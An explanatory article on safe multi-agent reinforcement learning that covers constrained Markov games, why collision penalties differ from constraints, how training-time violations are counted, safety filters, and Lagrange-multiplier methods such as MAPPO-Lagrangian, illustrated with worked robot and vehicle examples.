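# Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning: keeping constraints during training

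## Several agents learning together under safety constraints

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several agents can learn by trial and error in a shared environment while keeping collisions and other harmful events within a stated limit. The agents may be warehouse robots, drones, cars or the controllers of a road network. Trial and error makes this difficult because, unless something prevents it, an agent finds out which actions are dangerous by taking them.

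In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment (positions and speeds, say), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores that step. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent's policy gives the probability of taking each possible action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent is trained by running many episodes and adjusting the policy to raise the expected return.

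### From one agent to several

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, which *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) credits to Littman's 1994 work. At each step, every agent chooses an action, and these choices together, called the joint action, determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. The agents' rewards may agree or conflict. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reports that most work on safety deals with cooperative teams. In a fully cooperative team, all agents share one reward.

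Under centralized training with decentralized execution, the training procedure may use information about all agents, but each trained agent acts on its own observations. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) builds on MADDPG, an algorithm that works this way. Each agent in MADDPG has two neural networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates future return from the full state and all agents' actions, and is used only to train the actor, which chooses actions from its own agent's observations. After training, the actors run without the critics or any other link between them, so any coordination the critics helped to find must already be present in the separate actors.

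A constrained Markov game adds costs. A cost is a number that the environment charges for unsafe events, separately from the reward, and each cost has a budget. In the cooperative case the problem is to find the joint policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C^{i}(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big]\le d^{i}\ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

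Here $s_t$ is the state at step t, $\mathbf{a}_t$ the joint action, R the shared reward, $C^i$ the cost of agent i and $d^i$ its budget. In words: earn as much expected discounted reward as possible, while each agent's expected discounted cost stays within its budget. The limit binds an average over many episodes, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash now and then. It is also a condition on one policy, and says nothing about the policies that a learner tries on the way there. (The next section, "What counts as safe during training", separates the stronger and weaker promises.)

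Authors differ on what a cost may depend on. The formula above follows *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where each agent's cost depends on the joint action. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) let it depend only on the state and the agent's own action. They argue that an action's immediate effects are local and that it affects the other agents later, through the state. For example, when a car runs a red light, the disturbed traffic causes hazards soon afterwards. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) use a single cost and a single budget for the whole team. The choice matters for collisions, as a very small game shows.

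### Two robots at a crossing

In each episode, two robots reach a crossing from different sides at the same moment, and each chooses once whether to go or wait. They share one policy, receive identical observations, cannot signal each other, and choose independently at random, so each goes with the same probability p. If exactly one goes, it passes and the team earns a reward of 1. If both go, they collide and the team incurs a cost of 1.

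If two robots each independently try to pass with probability p, they collide with probability p², and exactly one passes with probability 2p(1−p). Without any constraint, the best choice is p = 0.5, at which one robot passes in half of all attempts and the two collide in a quarter of them. A budget of 0.01 allows collisions in at most 1% of attempts. Then p² ≤ 0.01, so p can be at most 0.1. At p = 0.1, one robot passes in only 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of attempts, and both wait in 81%.

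A coordinated rule, such as "the robot from the south goes, the other waits", lets one robot through every time and never causes a collision. The drop to 18% therefore comes from requiring safety of two robots that cannot act differently from each other, not from the safety requirement alone. Separate policies would let them act differently, and so would a shared policy with an observation that tells the robots apart. For instance, Zheng and colleagues train three simulated robots with one shared policy network, but each robot's observation includes its own position, so the same network can produce different actions.

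### Why a penalty for collisions is not a constraint

The obvious shortcut is to drop the budget and subtract a penalty w from the reward whenever the robots collide. The team then maximises 2p(1−p) − wp², and setting the derivative to zero gives p = 1/(2+w).

| Penalty w | Probability of going, p | Collisions | One robot passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 11% | 44% |
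| 8 | 0.10 | 1% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 9% |

A penalty of 8 happens to produce the 1% collision rate that the constraint requires, but a designer couldn't tell that from the penalty alone. The match also depends on the reward. If the designer doubles the reward for passing and keeps the penalty at 8, the best p becomes 1/6 and collisions rise to 2.8%. Under a constraint, the limit would stay at 1% after the same change.

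Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this argument for deep learning in general. They argue that a penalty coefficient only sets the trade-off between performance and the requirement, so the level the model reaches is a by-product. Finding a coefficient that gives the desired level usually takes repeated training runs. It took seven in one of their examples, where at least half of a network's parameters had to be removed. They also argue that constraints help with accountability, because relaxing a stated limit is a visible decision, while lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences, and they concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve. Kushwaha and colleagues likewise hold that, in reinforcement learning, a weighted sum of reward and cost needs tuning and does not guarantee that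 the constraint is met.

Tuning the penalty coefficient does not always help, because sometimes no value works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising cos x + w sin x instead. For every w below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. For every w above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is well within the limit but cos x is at its worst value. No w gives x = π/6, because minimising a weighted sum only finds points where the curve of achievable trade-offs bulges outward, and here the curve bends inward.

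Reinforcement learning has its own version of the problem, which *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the "scalarization fallacy". Some constrained problems have only randomised solutions, whereas an ordinary single-agent problem with one reward always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. For example, a single robot at a busy road earns 1 for going, which ends in a collision 10% of the time, and nothing for waiting. If collisions are limited to 1% of attempts, the best policy is to go in one attempt out of ten. With a penalty w for each collision, going is worth 1 − 0.1w, so the robot always goes if w is below 10 and never goes if w is above 10. At exactly 10, all policies score the same, so the score cannot identify the right one. The example with two robots avoids this only because their collisions grow with the square of p, which makes the trade-off a curve. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement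 Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) likewise presents a simple problem in which no linear combination of rewards can induce the optimal policy.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues trained three simulated agents to reach target positions without hitting one another, using a reward that included a penalty for collisions. Over 8,000 training episodes, the agents collided about 174,000 times when episodes could begin in unsafe positions, and about 195,000 times when random disturbances struck after every step. Both figures are averages over ten repetitions and amount to more than 20 collisions per episode. With a safety filter, which corrects proposed actions before the agents execute them, the same learner had about 4,000 collisions in either setting. The conditions were deliberately harsh, and a heavier penalty might have worked better, but agents can learn from a collision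 penalty only after they have collided.

The usual first step beyond a fixed penalty is to adjust the penalty coefficient during training, raising it while the cost exceeds its budget and lowering it otherwise. Such a coefficient is a Lagrange multiplier, covered in "Lagrange multipliers: charging agents for violations".

### What several agents add to the problem

Everything so far about penalties applies to a single agent too. The crossing also contains difficulties that a single agent never meets.

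Whether a robot can go safely depends on what the other robot does at the same moment. Gu and colleagues warn that joint actions can cause hazards even when each action is locally safe, and give the example of two cars that enter an unprotected junction unaware of each other. The collision cost cannot be split into two parts, c₁ and c₂, that each depend only on one robot's own action. The parts would have to add up to 0 when both robots wait, when only the first goes, and when only the second goes. Switching from waiting to going would then not change either part, so they would also add up to 0 when both robots go, where the actual cost is 1. Kushwaha and colleagues make the same point about collision avoidance in general, which concerns joint configurations that per-agent costs do not capture. If costs depend only on the state and each agent's own action, they can reflect a crash only through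 the state that follows it.

Checking joint actions directly takes a lot of computation because their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two robots with two actions each have four joint actions, while ten robots with five actions each have almost ten million. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) lists this growth as one of the field's two basic challenges, along with cooperating under individual safety constraints. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* avoids the problem by assuming that no agent's action affects another agent's state. This assumption lets the method scale well, but it excludes multi-robot coordination and therefore most collision problems.

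The other agents are learning too, and because they are part of each agent's environment, that environment changes whenever their policies do. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and Sheebaelhamd and colleagues identify it, together with constraints that span several agents, as the main difficulty in guaranteeing safety here. If the two robots instead have separate policies and each goes with probability 0.05, they collide in 0.25% of attempts, well inside the 1% budget. Taking the other's behaviour as fixed, each robot can correctly calculate that it may raise its own probability to 0.2, since 0.2 × 0.05 is 1%. If both do so in the same update, they collide in 4% of attempts. A centralized critic helps because it takes every agent's actions into account, but its forecasts are still based on the other agents' current behaviour rather than their behaviour after the next update. This is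 one reason some trust-region methods update the agents one after another.

The last difficulty is that a team cost doesn't show whose action should change. Zheng and colleagues study three robots that push a shared package around obstacles towards a goal. When the package drifts towards an obstacle, one robot may need to push sideways while the other two carry on. If all three receive the same cost, their corrections conflict and the team ends in deadlock. Zheng and colleagues therefore use a differentiable simulator to compute, at each step, how strongly each robot's action affects the safety margin of the whole episode, and they divide any new cost among the robots in proportion. The individual costs still average out to the original team cost.

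With one obstacle, teams trained this way reached the goal while keeping the required clearance in 35.6% of test episodes. Four variants that spread the blame equally did so in 0 to 5.6%. The equal-blame teams kept their clearance in 58 to 75% of episodes but reached the goal in 8.4% at most. They had learned to stay safe by making little progress, much like the two robots that wait 81% of the time. Unequal blame would also break the symmetry between the robots in the crossing. If they have separate policies and only one is penalized for collisions, that one learns to wait and the other can go.

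Dividing blame does not always give better results. With three obstacles, the combined success rate fell to 3.5%, and teams with divided blame kept their clearance far less often than those with equal blame (17% of episodes against 50 to 71%). In a traffic-control task, one equal-blame variant completed more trips than the method with divided blame, while both kept the time above the congestion limit below 1% of what unconstrained training produced. Dividing blame probably matters most where agents must do visibly different things at the same moment. All these rates were measured on finished policies, so they do not include breaches during training. The method also measures how much an action influenced the margin but not in which direction, so a robot pulling the package away from an obstacle can receive as much blame as one pushing it in.

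## What counts as safe during training

Counting constraint violations during training requires defining a violation. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints during training and deployment. This definition does not specify what quantity a method bounds, when the bound starts to hold, or whether it applies to each agent or only to the team as a whole. Methods described as "safe during training" differ widely on all three points.

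### What, from when, and for whom

Most methods bound an expected cost. Suppose the cost counts collisions and the budget is 0.1 per episode. A policy that collides once in every tenth episode meets this budget, and over 1,000 episodes it will have about 100 collisions. A policy that has ten collisions in one episode out of a hundred, and none in the others, meets it too. A limit on the probability of a violation distinguishes the two, since the first policy violates in 10% of episodes and the second in 1%. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes constraints on an average cost from constraints that must hold with probability one. Under the second kind, good episodes can't make up for bad ones. A state-wise constraint is even stricter, because it must hold at every time step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example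 of a robot arm's torque limits, which can permanently damage the hardware if exceeded once.

The violation rate also depends on whether violations are counted per step or per episode. If agents break a constraint in 1% of steps, and steps are independent, then 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one violation. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), which presents a method for state-wise constraints, uses the stricter per-episode count, where any penalty for breaking a constraint makes the whole episode a violation. But it counts violations on held-out episodes, so the figure describes the learned policy and leaves out violations during training.

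Policies can cause far more collisions during training than in tests afterwards. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained policies for simulated cars at a roundabout and an intersection. With the safest of their three reward functions, the cars still had 0.38 to 0.64 collisions per kilometre in the last training iteration, including contacts with the lane boundary. The same policies had only 0.05 per kilometre when tested on the map they had trained on. The rate was higher in training mainly because the agents vary their actions at random to explore. The test rate was roughly a tenth of the training rate, even though the training rate was measured at the end, when the policies were at their best.

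A guarantee can therefore start at different moments. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves zero violation, with high probability, for the final policy its algorithm returns. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues bound the probability of a catastrophic failure at every training iteration. *Trial without Error* (2017) defines an agent as safe if it never takes a catastrophic action during training, starting with its first action. Under this definition, a car may drive slowly while it learns, but it may never hit a pedestrian.

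It also matters whether the limit applies to each agent, as in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025), or to the whole team, as in the method of Zheng and colleagues. Suppose ten robots each have a limit of 0.1 collisions per episode. Their limits add up to one, but each collision counts against both robots involved, so the team can have up to 0.5 collisions per episode. A team limit of 0.1 is five times stricter, but it allows the same robot to be in every collision. The choice also affects how results are counted. Xu and colleagues, for example, count a collision between two vehicles twice.

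### Adding up violations over many episodes

Theoretical work usually judges a whole training run by a single number, the cumulative violation. Let $J_C(\pi_k)$ be the expected cost of the policy $\pi_k$ that the agents use in episode k, and d the budget. Over K episodes there are two ways to add up the excess:

$$V_{\text{net}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad V_{+}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\;J_C(\pi_k)-d\}.$$

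In the net sum $V_{\text{net}}$, an episode below the budget can cancel an episode above it. The sum $V_{+}$ keeps only the positive part of each term, so nothing cancels. For example, if the budget is 1 and the policies' expected costs alternate between 0 and 2, the terms alternate between −1 and +1. After 1,000 episodes, $V_{\text{net}}$ is 0 but $V_{+}$ is 500, because every second policy exceeded the budget by 100%.

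Real algorithms do behave like this. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, explain that methods based on Lagrange multipliers tend to oscillate around the best safe policy. The policies converge on average, but the latest one keeps swinging between too cautious and unsafe. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) had already noted that such an agent can violate its constraints heavily while the net sum stays small. A small net sum does bound the expected cost of a mixture of the policies. If $V_{\text{net}}$ is at most 100 after 10,000 episodes, picking one of the 10,000 policies at random gives an expected cost at most 0.01 above the budget. This mixture could be deployed after training, but the bound gives little information about any particular training episode.

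The multi-agent theory starts from the weaker sum. In *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) study two players who compete for reward but share one budget, and whose actions do not affect each other's states. They prove that the violation grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. However, they add up all the episodes before taking the positive part, so the alternating policies would have zero violation by their measure.

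Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort single-agent algorithms by this distinction. Some bound only the net sum. Others bound $V_{+}$, and the strictest keep it at exactly zero, which means that every policy used in training meets the budget. A bound on $V_{+}$ is stronger than one on the net sum, but it can still allow violations. For an earlier algorithm, OptCMDP, the bound grows with the square root of K. Leaving out the constants, that allows a total excess of 100 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.01 per episode on average, and 1,000 after a million, or 0.001 per episode. Müller and colleagues obtained the first efficient Lagrange-multiplier method whose $V_{+}$ provably grows more slowly than K, by adding terms that damp the oscillation. In small test problems, $V_{+}$ grew more slowly than K for their method but not for the undamped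 versions.

$V_{+}$ is based on expected values, so even when it is zero, a budget of 0.1 permits a collision in one of every ten episodes on average. A budget of 0.00001 per episode would be enough to keep the chance of any collision in 1,000 training episodes to at most 1%, but checking such a small number from experience would take far more than 1,000 episodes.

### The guarantees in order of strength

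The table runs from the weakest guarantee to the strongest.

| Guarantee | What it still allows | Methods that claim it |
|---|---|---|
| The final policy, or a mixture of all policies, meets the expected budget | Any number of violations while learning | Standard Lagrange multipliers; algorithms that certify only the policy they return |
| $V_{+}$ grows more slowly than the number of episodes | Violations that become rarer or smaller but may never stop | Damped Lagrange multipliers; some model-based algorithms |
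| Every policy used in training meets the expected budget | Collisions in single episodes, as far as the budget permits | Trust-region updates, in theory; cautious model-based algorithms that start from a known safe policy |
| Every policy used in training keeps the probability of a violation below a limit | Rare bad episodes, of any severity | Critics that deliberately overestimate danger |
| No violation at any step, from the first one on | Nothing, as long as the assumptions hold | Shields; barrier-function filters with recursive feasibility |

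The order of the third and fourth rows depends on the limits they set. An expected budget of 0.1 collisions per episode also caps the probability of a collision at 10%, because every episode with a collision adds at least 1 to the count. A budget of 1 doesn't limit that probability, since a policy could collide once in every episode and stay within it. Many guarantees in the middle rows also have a second probability, which is the chance that they hold for the whole training run. If that chance is 95%, for example, there is no guarantee in the remaining 5% of cases.

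The last row is the most demanding and depends most on its assumptions. The filter of Xu and colleagues rules out collisions for any policy, provided that the cars move as the model predicts, start in a state from which all of them can still stop safely, cooperate, and exchange their states and routes without delay. The proof covers only the moments when the controller acts, which are 0.1 seconds apart. At the speed limit of 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres between them. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) has a guarantee that holds in continuous time, but its simulation runs in discrete steps. Its agents stayed safe through nearly all of training, while the learned methods used for comparison were unsafe early on. The few violations came from the discrete steps, from ignoring some neighbours and from agents not seeing everything.

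A record of no collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than a guarantee. With the safety filter, the agents of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues had no collisions in training or testing under normal conditions. But its designers state that it does not guarantee zero violations, and thousands of collisions occurred with it under the harsher conditions described earlier. Xu and colleagues tested an older type of filter that also prevented every collision in 20 training runs. In 19 of those runs, however, the cars at some point entered a state from which the planned emergency braking would have violated a required clearance.

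### Two places where a filter can act

A safety filter can protect the agents during training or only after it. A filter in the loop prevents collisions while the agents collect training data, and the agents learn in an environment where the filter is always present. A post-hoc filter is added to a policy that was trained without it. This can make the deployed system just as safe, because a filter like that of Xu and colleagues works with any policy, but it doesn't prevent collisions during training.

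Sheebaelhamd and colleagues write that designers can correct the policy after training if they have an accurate simulation or a model of the environment, but that the correction has to be there from the start if safety must hold during learning as well. Xu and colleagues attach the same filter to finished policies and also run it inside the training loop. Designers may remove a filter from the loop after training, but they then lose the per-step guarantee, and safety depends on what the policy has learned.

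### Do collisions in simulation matter?

Nearly all experiments in this field take place in simulators, where a crash harms nobody. One could argue that these crashes shouldn't count, that agents should crash as often as it helps them learn, and that only the final policy has to be safe, with a post-hoc filter if necessary.

Avoiding danger in training can make agents less safe once deployed. In a navigation task in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), several methods learned only from real trajectories, which rarely entered the region with a trap. Their agents never learned to recognise the trap and frequently crashed into it after deployment. The paper's proposed method didn't visit the trap in training either, but it learned from synthetic trajectories and correctly classified all the unsafe states. Agents therefore need information about danger, but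 they can sometimes get it from synthetic data instead of real crashes.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) accepts much of the objection. It suggests that agents might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world, but that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. *Trial without Error* is more pessimistic because the most safety-critical tasks are those that involve people, and for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars and drones, which must be safe throughout their operation but are too complex to simulate with high accuracy.

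Policies trained at one site can be less safe at another. The safest policies of Xu and colleagues had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on the map used in training and 0.59 on a new map. More training at the new site is the obvious remedy, but trial and error is dangerous at a real site. Xu and colleagues simulated this further training with deliberately unsafe policies. Half of the runs used the familiar map and half used the new one. Without a filter, the cars averaged 2.29 collisions per kilometre during training, or 0.96 with a reward that signals danger earlier. With a filter that looks ahead until every car has stopped, they had no collisions in any of the 20 runs.

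Some direct evidence supports training on real machines. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a cautious policy made with a simulator or recorded data, and let the agent improve on it under a safety budget. They tested the method in simulated benchmarks and on hardware, though with a single agent. There is less evidence for several agents. Xu and colleagues' new map was simulated, and they leave tests with physical vehicles to future work.

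The objection seems to hold only for the first stage of training. Xu and colleagues run that stage without any filter in a simulator, where violations do no harm. Once agents continue to learn on real machines or at a real site, the violations are real too. A count of simulated collisions can then help forecast the harm in that later stage.

### Why safety from the first step needs prior knowledge

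Suppose a learner faces two unmarked switches, one harmless and one that starts a fire. Before the first press, it has the same information whichever switch is dangerous, so it presses the left one with the same probability in both cases. If it has to press a switch, any algorithm therefore starts the fire with a probability of at least one half in at least one of the two cases. Pressing neither is a safe choice only if the learner knows that waiting is harmless, which it isn't for a car on a motorway. Sootla and colleagues therefore say that unknown costs unavoidably lead to violations, and their method aims to reduce violations in training by scheduling the safety budget.

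The missing knowledge can take the form of a model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) observe that only external knowledge can keep an agent from ever visiting an undesirable state. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the safeguard needs a model that identifies in advance the states from which the car can no longer avoid falling. The model can be coarse and leave out everything irrelevant to safety, but it must err on the side of caution, because the guarantee fails if the real environment can do something the model rules out.

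A known safe policy can take the place of a model. Yu and colleagues assume that the agent knows one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, and knows what that cost is. It estimates everything else cautiously, adding one margin to the average observed cost for noise and another for what it doesn't yet know about the environment's behaviour. It may use a new policy only if the policy meets the budget under these inflated costs. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) describes how an algorithm of this kind progresses. At first the margins are so wide that no policy passes, not even the safe one, so the agent runs the safe policy and gathers data. After several episodes the margins have shrunk enough for the safe policy to pass comfortably. Policies close to it then pass too, and the agent can begin to improve.

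How much reward the agent gives up during learning depends on how far the known safe policy's cost is below the budget. Yu and colleagues give a bound on this loss that is inversely proportional to that gap. With a budget of 1, a safe policy with a cost of 0.9 gives a bound five times as large as one with a cost of 0.5.

The existence of a safe policy is not enough to rule out violations during training. Müller and colleagues assume only that one exists, and their algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the environment, but they prove that violations become rare or small, not that none occur. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an intermediate guarantee. Its algorithm may run unsafe policies during an initial estimation phase, but afterward, with high probability, every policy it runs is safe.

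The third form is a safe fallback that can take over in the middle of an episode, which is the cautious policy's role in the method of Wendl and colleagues. At each step, the algorithm adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action and the cautious policy takes over afterwards. With a budget of 1, a cost of 0.4 so far and no discounting, the agent may go ahead if the forecast is 0.5, but the cautious policy acts instead if it is 0.7. With high probability, this rule keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode, provided that the cautious policy is safe and the learned model's error estimates are reliable. The cautious policy can come from an imperfect simulator, but its designers then need a bound on how far the simulator can be from reality.

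With several agents, a fallback has to be safe for all of them together. If a car brakes hard, the car behind it may not be able to stop in time. Xu and colleagues therefore predict what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route after an action, and they allow the action only if this joint manoeuvre would be safe. Because the check relies on this joint prediction, the cars have to exchange states and routes, and the guarantee doesn't cover pedestrians or human drivers.

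Collecting prior knowledge may also have caused violations. The filter of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues relies on a neural network that predicts how each action changes the distances between agents. To train this network, they first ran episodes in which the agents started in random positions and acted at random. Their collision counts cover the 8,000 episodes of the main training but exclude this earlier phase, which would have been the most dangerous part on real drones.

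## Lagrange multipliers: charging agents for violations

Agents that start without a model or a known safe policy can still react to their own violations. The training algorithm can penalize them for cost using an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier mentioned in the first section. The designer sets the limit on cost, and the algorithm searches for the weight that enforces it.

### From a constraint to a price

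Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of a joint policy π, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost and d the budget. The Lagrangian combines them into one number:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

Gu and colleagues' argument for this form can be read as a game. The agents choose a policy, and an opponent then chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent raises λ without limit and L falls towards minus infinity. If the policy stays within the budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to the expected return. The agents therefore do best with the highest-return policy that meets the budget, which solves the original problem.

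A learning algorithm has no perfect opponent, so it alternates between small steps for both sides. Zheng and colleagues write the basic form, for policy parameters θ, as

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta L(\theta_k,\lambda_k),\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta_\lambda\,(J_C(\theta_k)-d)\}.$$

The policy update holds the multiplier λ fixed. The budget d then contributes only a constant, which drops out, so the agents do ordinary reinforcement learning on reward minus λ times cost. The multiplier update changes λ in proportion to the measured cost minus d, but never lets it fall below zero.

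Training agents against a given price reverses the order of the game, because the price now comes first and the policy second. The reversed game has the same value only under certain conditions. For a single agent, under mild assumptions, the values are equal if some policy stays strictly inside the limit (Slater's condition). *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) relies on this result for a team whose members choose their actions independently. That step seems less secure. A single agent can reach any average of two policies, for instance by flipping a coin before each episode to choose between them. Independent agents can't do this unless they share the coin, so their curve of achievable trade-offs may bend inward. In that case there may be no price that gives the right policy, as in the cosine example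 of the first section.

### How violations set the price

The crossing with two robots doesn't have this problem, and it shows how agents can violate a constraint while the algorithm searches for the right multiplier. With multiplier m, the Lagrangian is 2p(1−p) − m(p² − 0.01). For a given m, the best response is p = 1/(2+m), as with a fixed penalty, so the robots meet the 1% collision limit when m reaches 8. If the algorithm starts from m = 0, the robots begin at p = 0.5 and collide in a quarter of all attempts.

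Each update adds s(p² − 0.01) to m, where s is the step size. As long as m never hits its floor of zero, it equals s times the sum of the excess costs so far. For m to reach 8, that sum must reach 8/s.

| Step size s | Excess cost summed over all updates | Collisions above the budget, at 1,000 attempts per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 800 |
| 33.3 | 0.24 | 240 |

The multiplier is thus learned through constraint violations. A better policy update can't avoid them, because their sum follows from the multiplier update alone. Starting with a higher multiplier reduces the violations needed to raise it to the right level, but choosing that starting value well again requires some idea of the right penalty.

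Large steps also look best in the table, which assumes that the robots switch immediately to the best policy for each new price. At s = 33.3, the first update then raises m by 0.24 × 33.3, to 8. Suppose instead that p changes at each update by only 0.01 times the slope of the Lagrangian. The collision rate then stays above 1% for several updates, and m climbs to about 25. The excesses in those updates add up to 0.74, three times as much as before. The price is now so high that the robots go with a probability of only about 0.04. One of them passes in 8% of attempts instead of 18%, and m needs roughly 50 updates to come down to 12. As m settles back towards 8, the sum of all excesses still tends to 0.24, because the cautious updates cancel the earlier violations. This is the gap between $V_{\text{net}}$ and $V_{+}$ from the previous section.

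Random variation in the number of collisions adds to the problem. With 100 attempts per update, a 1% collision rate means one collision on average, but often none or two. A difference of one collision changes the measured rate by 0.01, which moves the multiplier by 10 at a step size of 1,000.

Theorists therefore tend to use smaller steps for longer runs. If s is 1/√K in a run of K updates, the total excess in the crossing is at most 8√K, so the average per update shrinks as the run gets longer. Ding and colleagues prove a bound of the same form on net violation for two competing players, as described in the previous section. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. It gives the same rate for regret, which measures how far the players fall short of the best constrained play in hindsight.

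### MAPPO-Lagrangian step by step

Two methods from 2021 brought constraints into multi-agent learning before MAPPO-Lagrangian. In Safe Dec-PG, by Lu and colleagues, neighbouring agents alternate between updating policies and multipliers, and reach agreement over a communication network. Gu and colleagues object that this agreement forces neighbours to share policy parameters, which can rule out better solutions. CMIX, by Liu and colleagues, extends a method that combines the agents' value estimates into a team value. It changes the reward to account for peak violations, but offers no rigorous guarantee during training.

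Gu and colleagues then added multipliers to MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the common algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). One round of their method, with one cost per agent, runs as follows.

1. The agents act with their current policies and record what happens. From these records, critics estimate advantages. An action's reward advantage $A_R$ is how much more return it brings than the policy's average in that state, and its cost advantage $A_C$ is the same for cost.
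2. The algorithm puts the agents in random order, takes the first one and sets its multiplier λ to 0.
3. It computes the priced advantage $A = A_R - \lambda A_C$. An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5 gets 1.5 at λ = 1, but −2 at λ = 8.
4. It makes actions with a positive priced advantage more likely and the others less likely. If r is an action's new probability divided by its old one, the update maximises the average of $\min\{rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A\}$. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good action by more than 20% brings no further gain.
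5. It estimates the agent's expected cost under the changed policy and raises λ if this is over the budget, or lowers it if it is under.
6. After repeating steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times, it moves on to the next agent. It reweights the reward advantages by the new probabilities of the actions of agents it has already updated, so later agents take those changes into account.

λ restarts at 0 for every agent in every round, so the first policy step always ignores cost. The restarts also mean that the total of 8/s from the crossing doesn't apply to a whole training run. Instead, each round needs enough steps to find a suitable λ. Gu and colleagues used five, and they concede that this can be too few early in training. More steps would bring each round closer to the exact solution but require more computation.

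Clipping keeps policies from changing abruptly, but it also limits how quickly they can respond when the multiplier changes. In a version that keeps its multiplier between rounds, this delay can make the multiplier overshoot, as a similar delay did at the crossing.

The reweighting in step 6 applies only to reward, so each cost advantage still depends on the agent's own action and on how the others behaved when the data was collected. If the first robot at the crossing has just become more likely to go, the second learns that passing now earns the team less reward, but not that it is more dangerous. Trust-region methods such as MACPO, which Gu and colleagues introduced alongside MAPPO-Lagrangian, deal with this by limiting how much all the policies may change together.

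### Who should pay for a shared cost

MAPPO-Lagrangian gives each agent its own costs. Zheng and colleagues developed SafeDiSTL for costs shared by the whole team. This method, described in the first section, divides the penalty among agents according to each one's influence on the safety margin.

SafeDiSTL charges a violation only for the amount by which it exceeds the worst earlier one in the same episode. If the package cuts into its required clearance by 0, 2, 1 and 5 centimetres in successive steps, the charges are 0, 2, 0 and 3, which add up to the episode's worst violation of 5. The budget therefore limits the average worst violation, and a long breach is charged the same as a short one of equal depth.

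Suppose the three agents' influences at the last step are 6, 3 and 1, so their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The method multiplies each share by the number of agents and by the charge of 3, which gives individual charges of 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, with an average of 3. The same multiplier λ weights every agent's charge, and λ is still updated from the undivided team cost, so agents can't make the budget easier to meet by shifting charges to one another.

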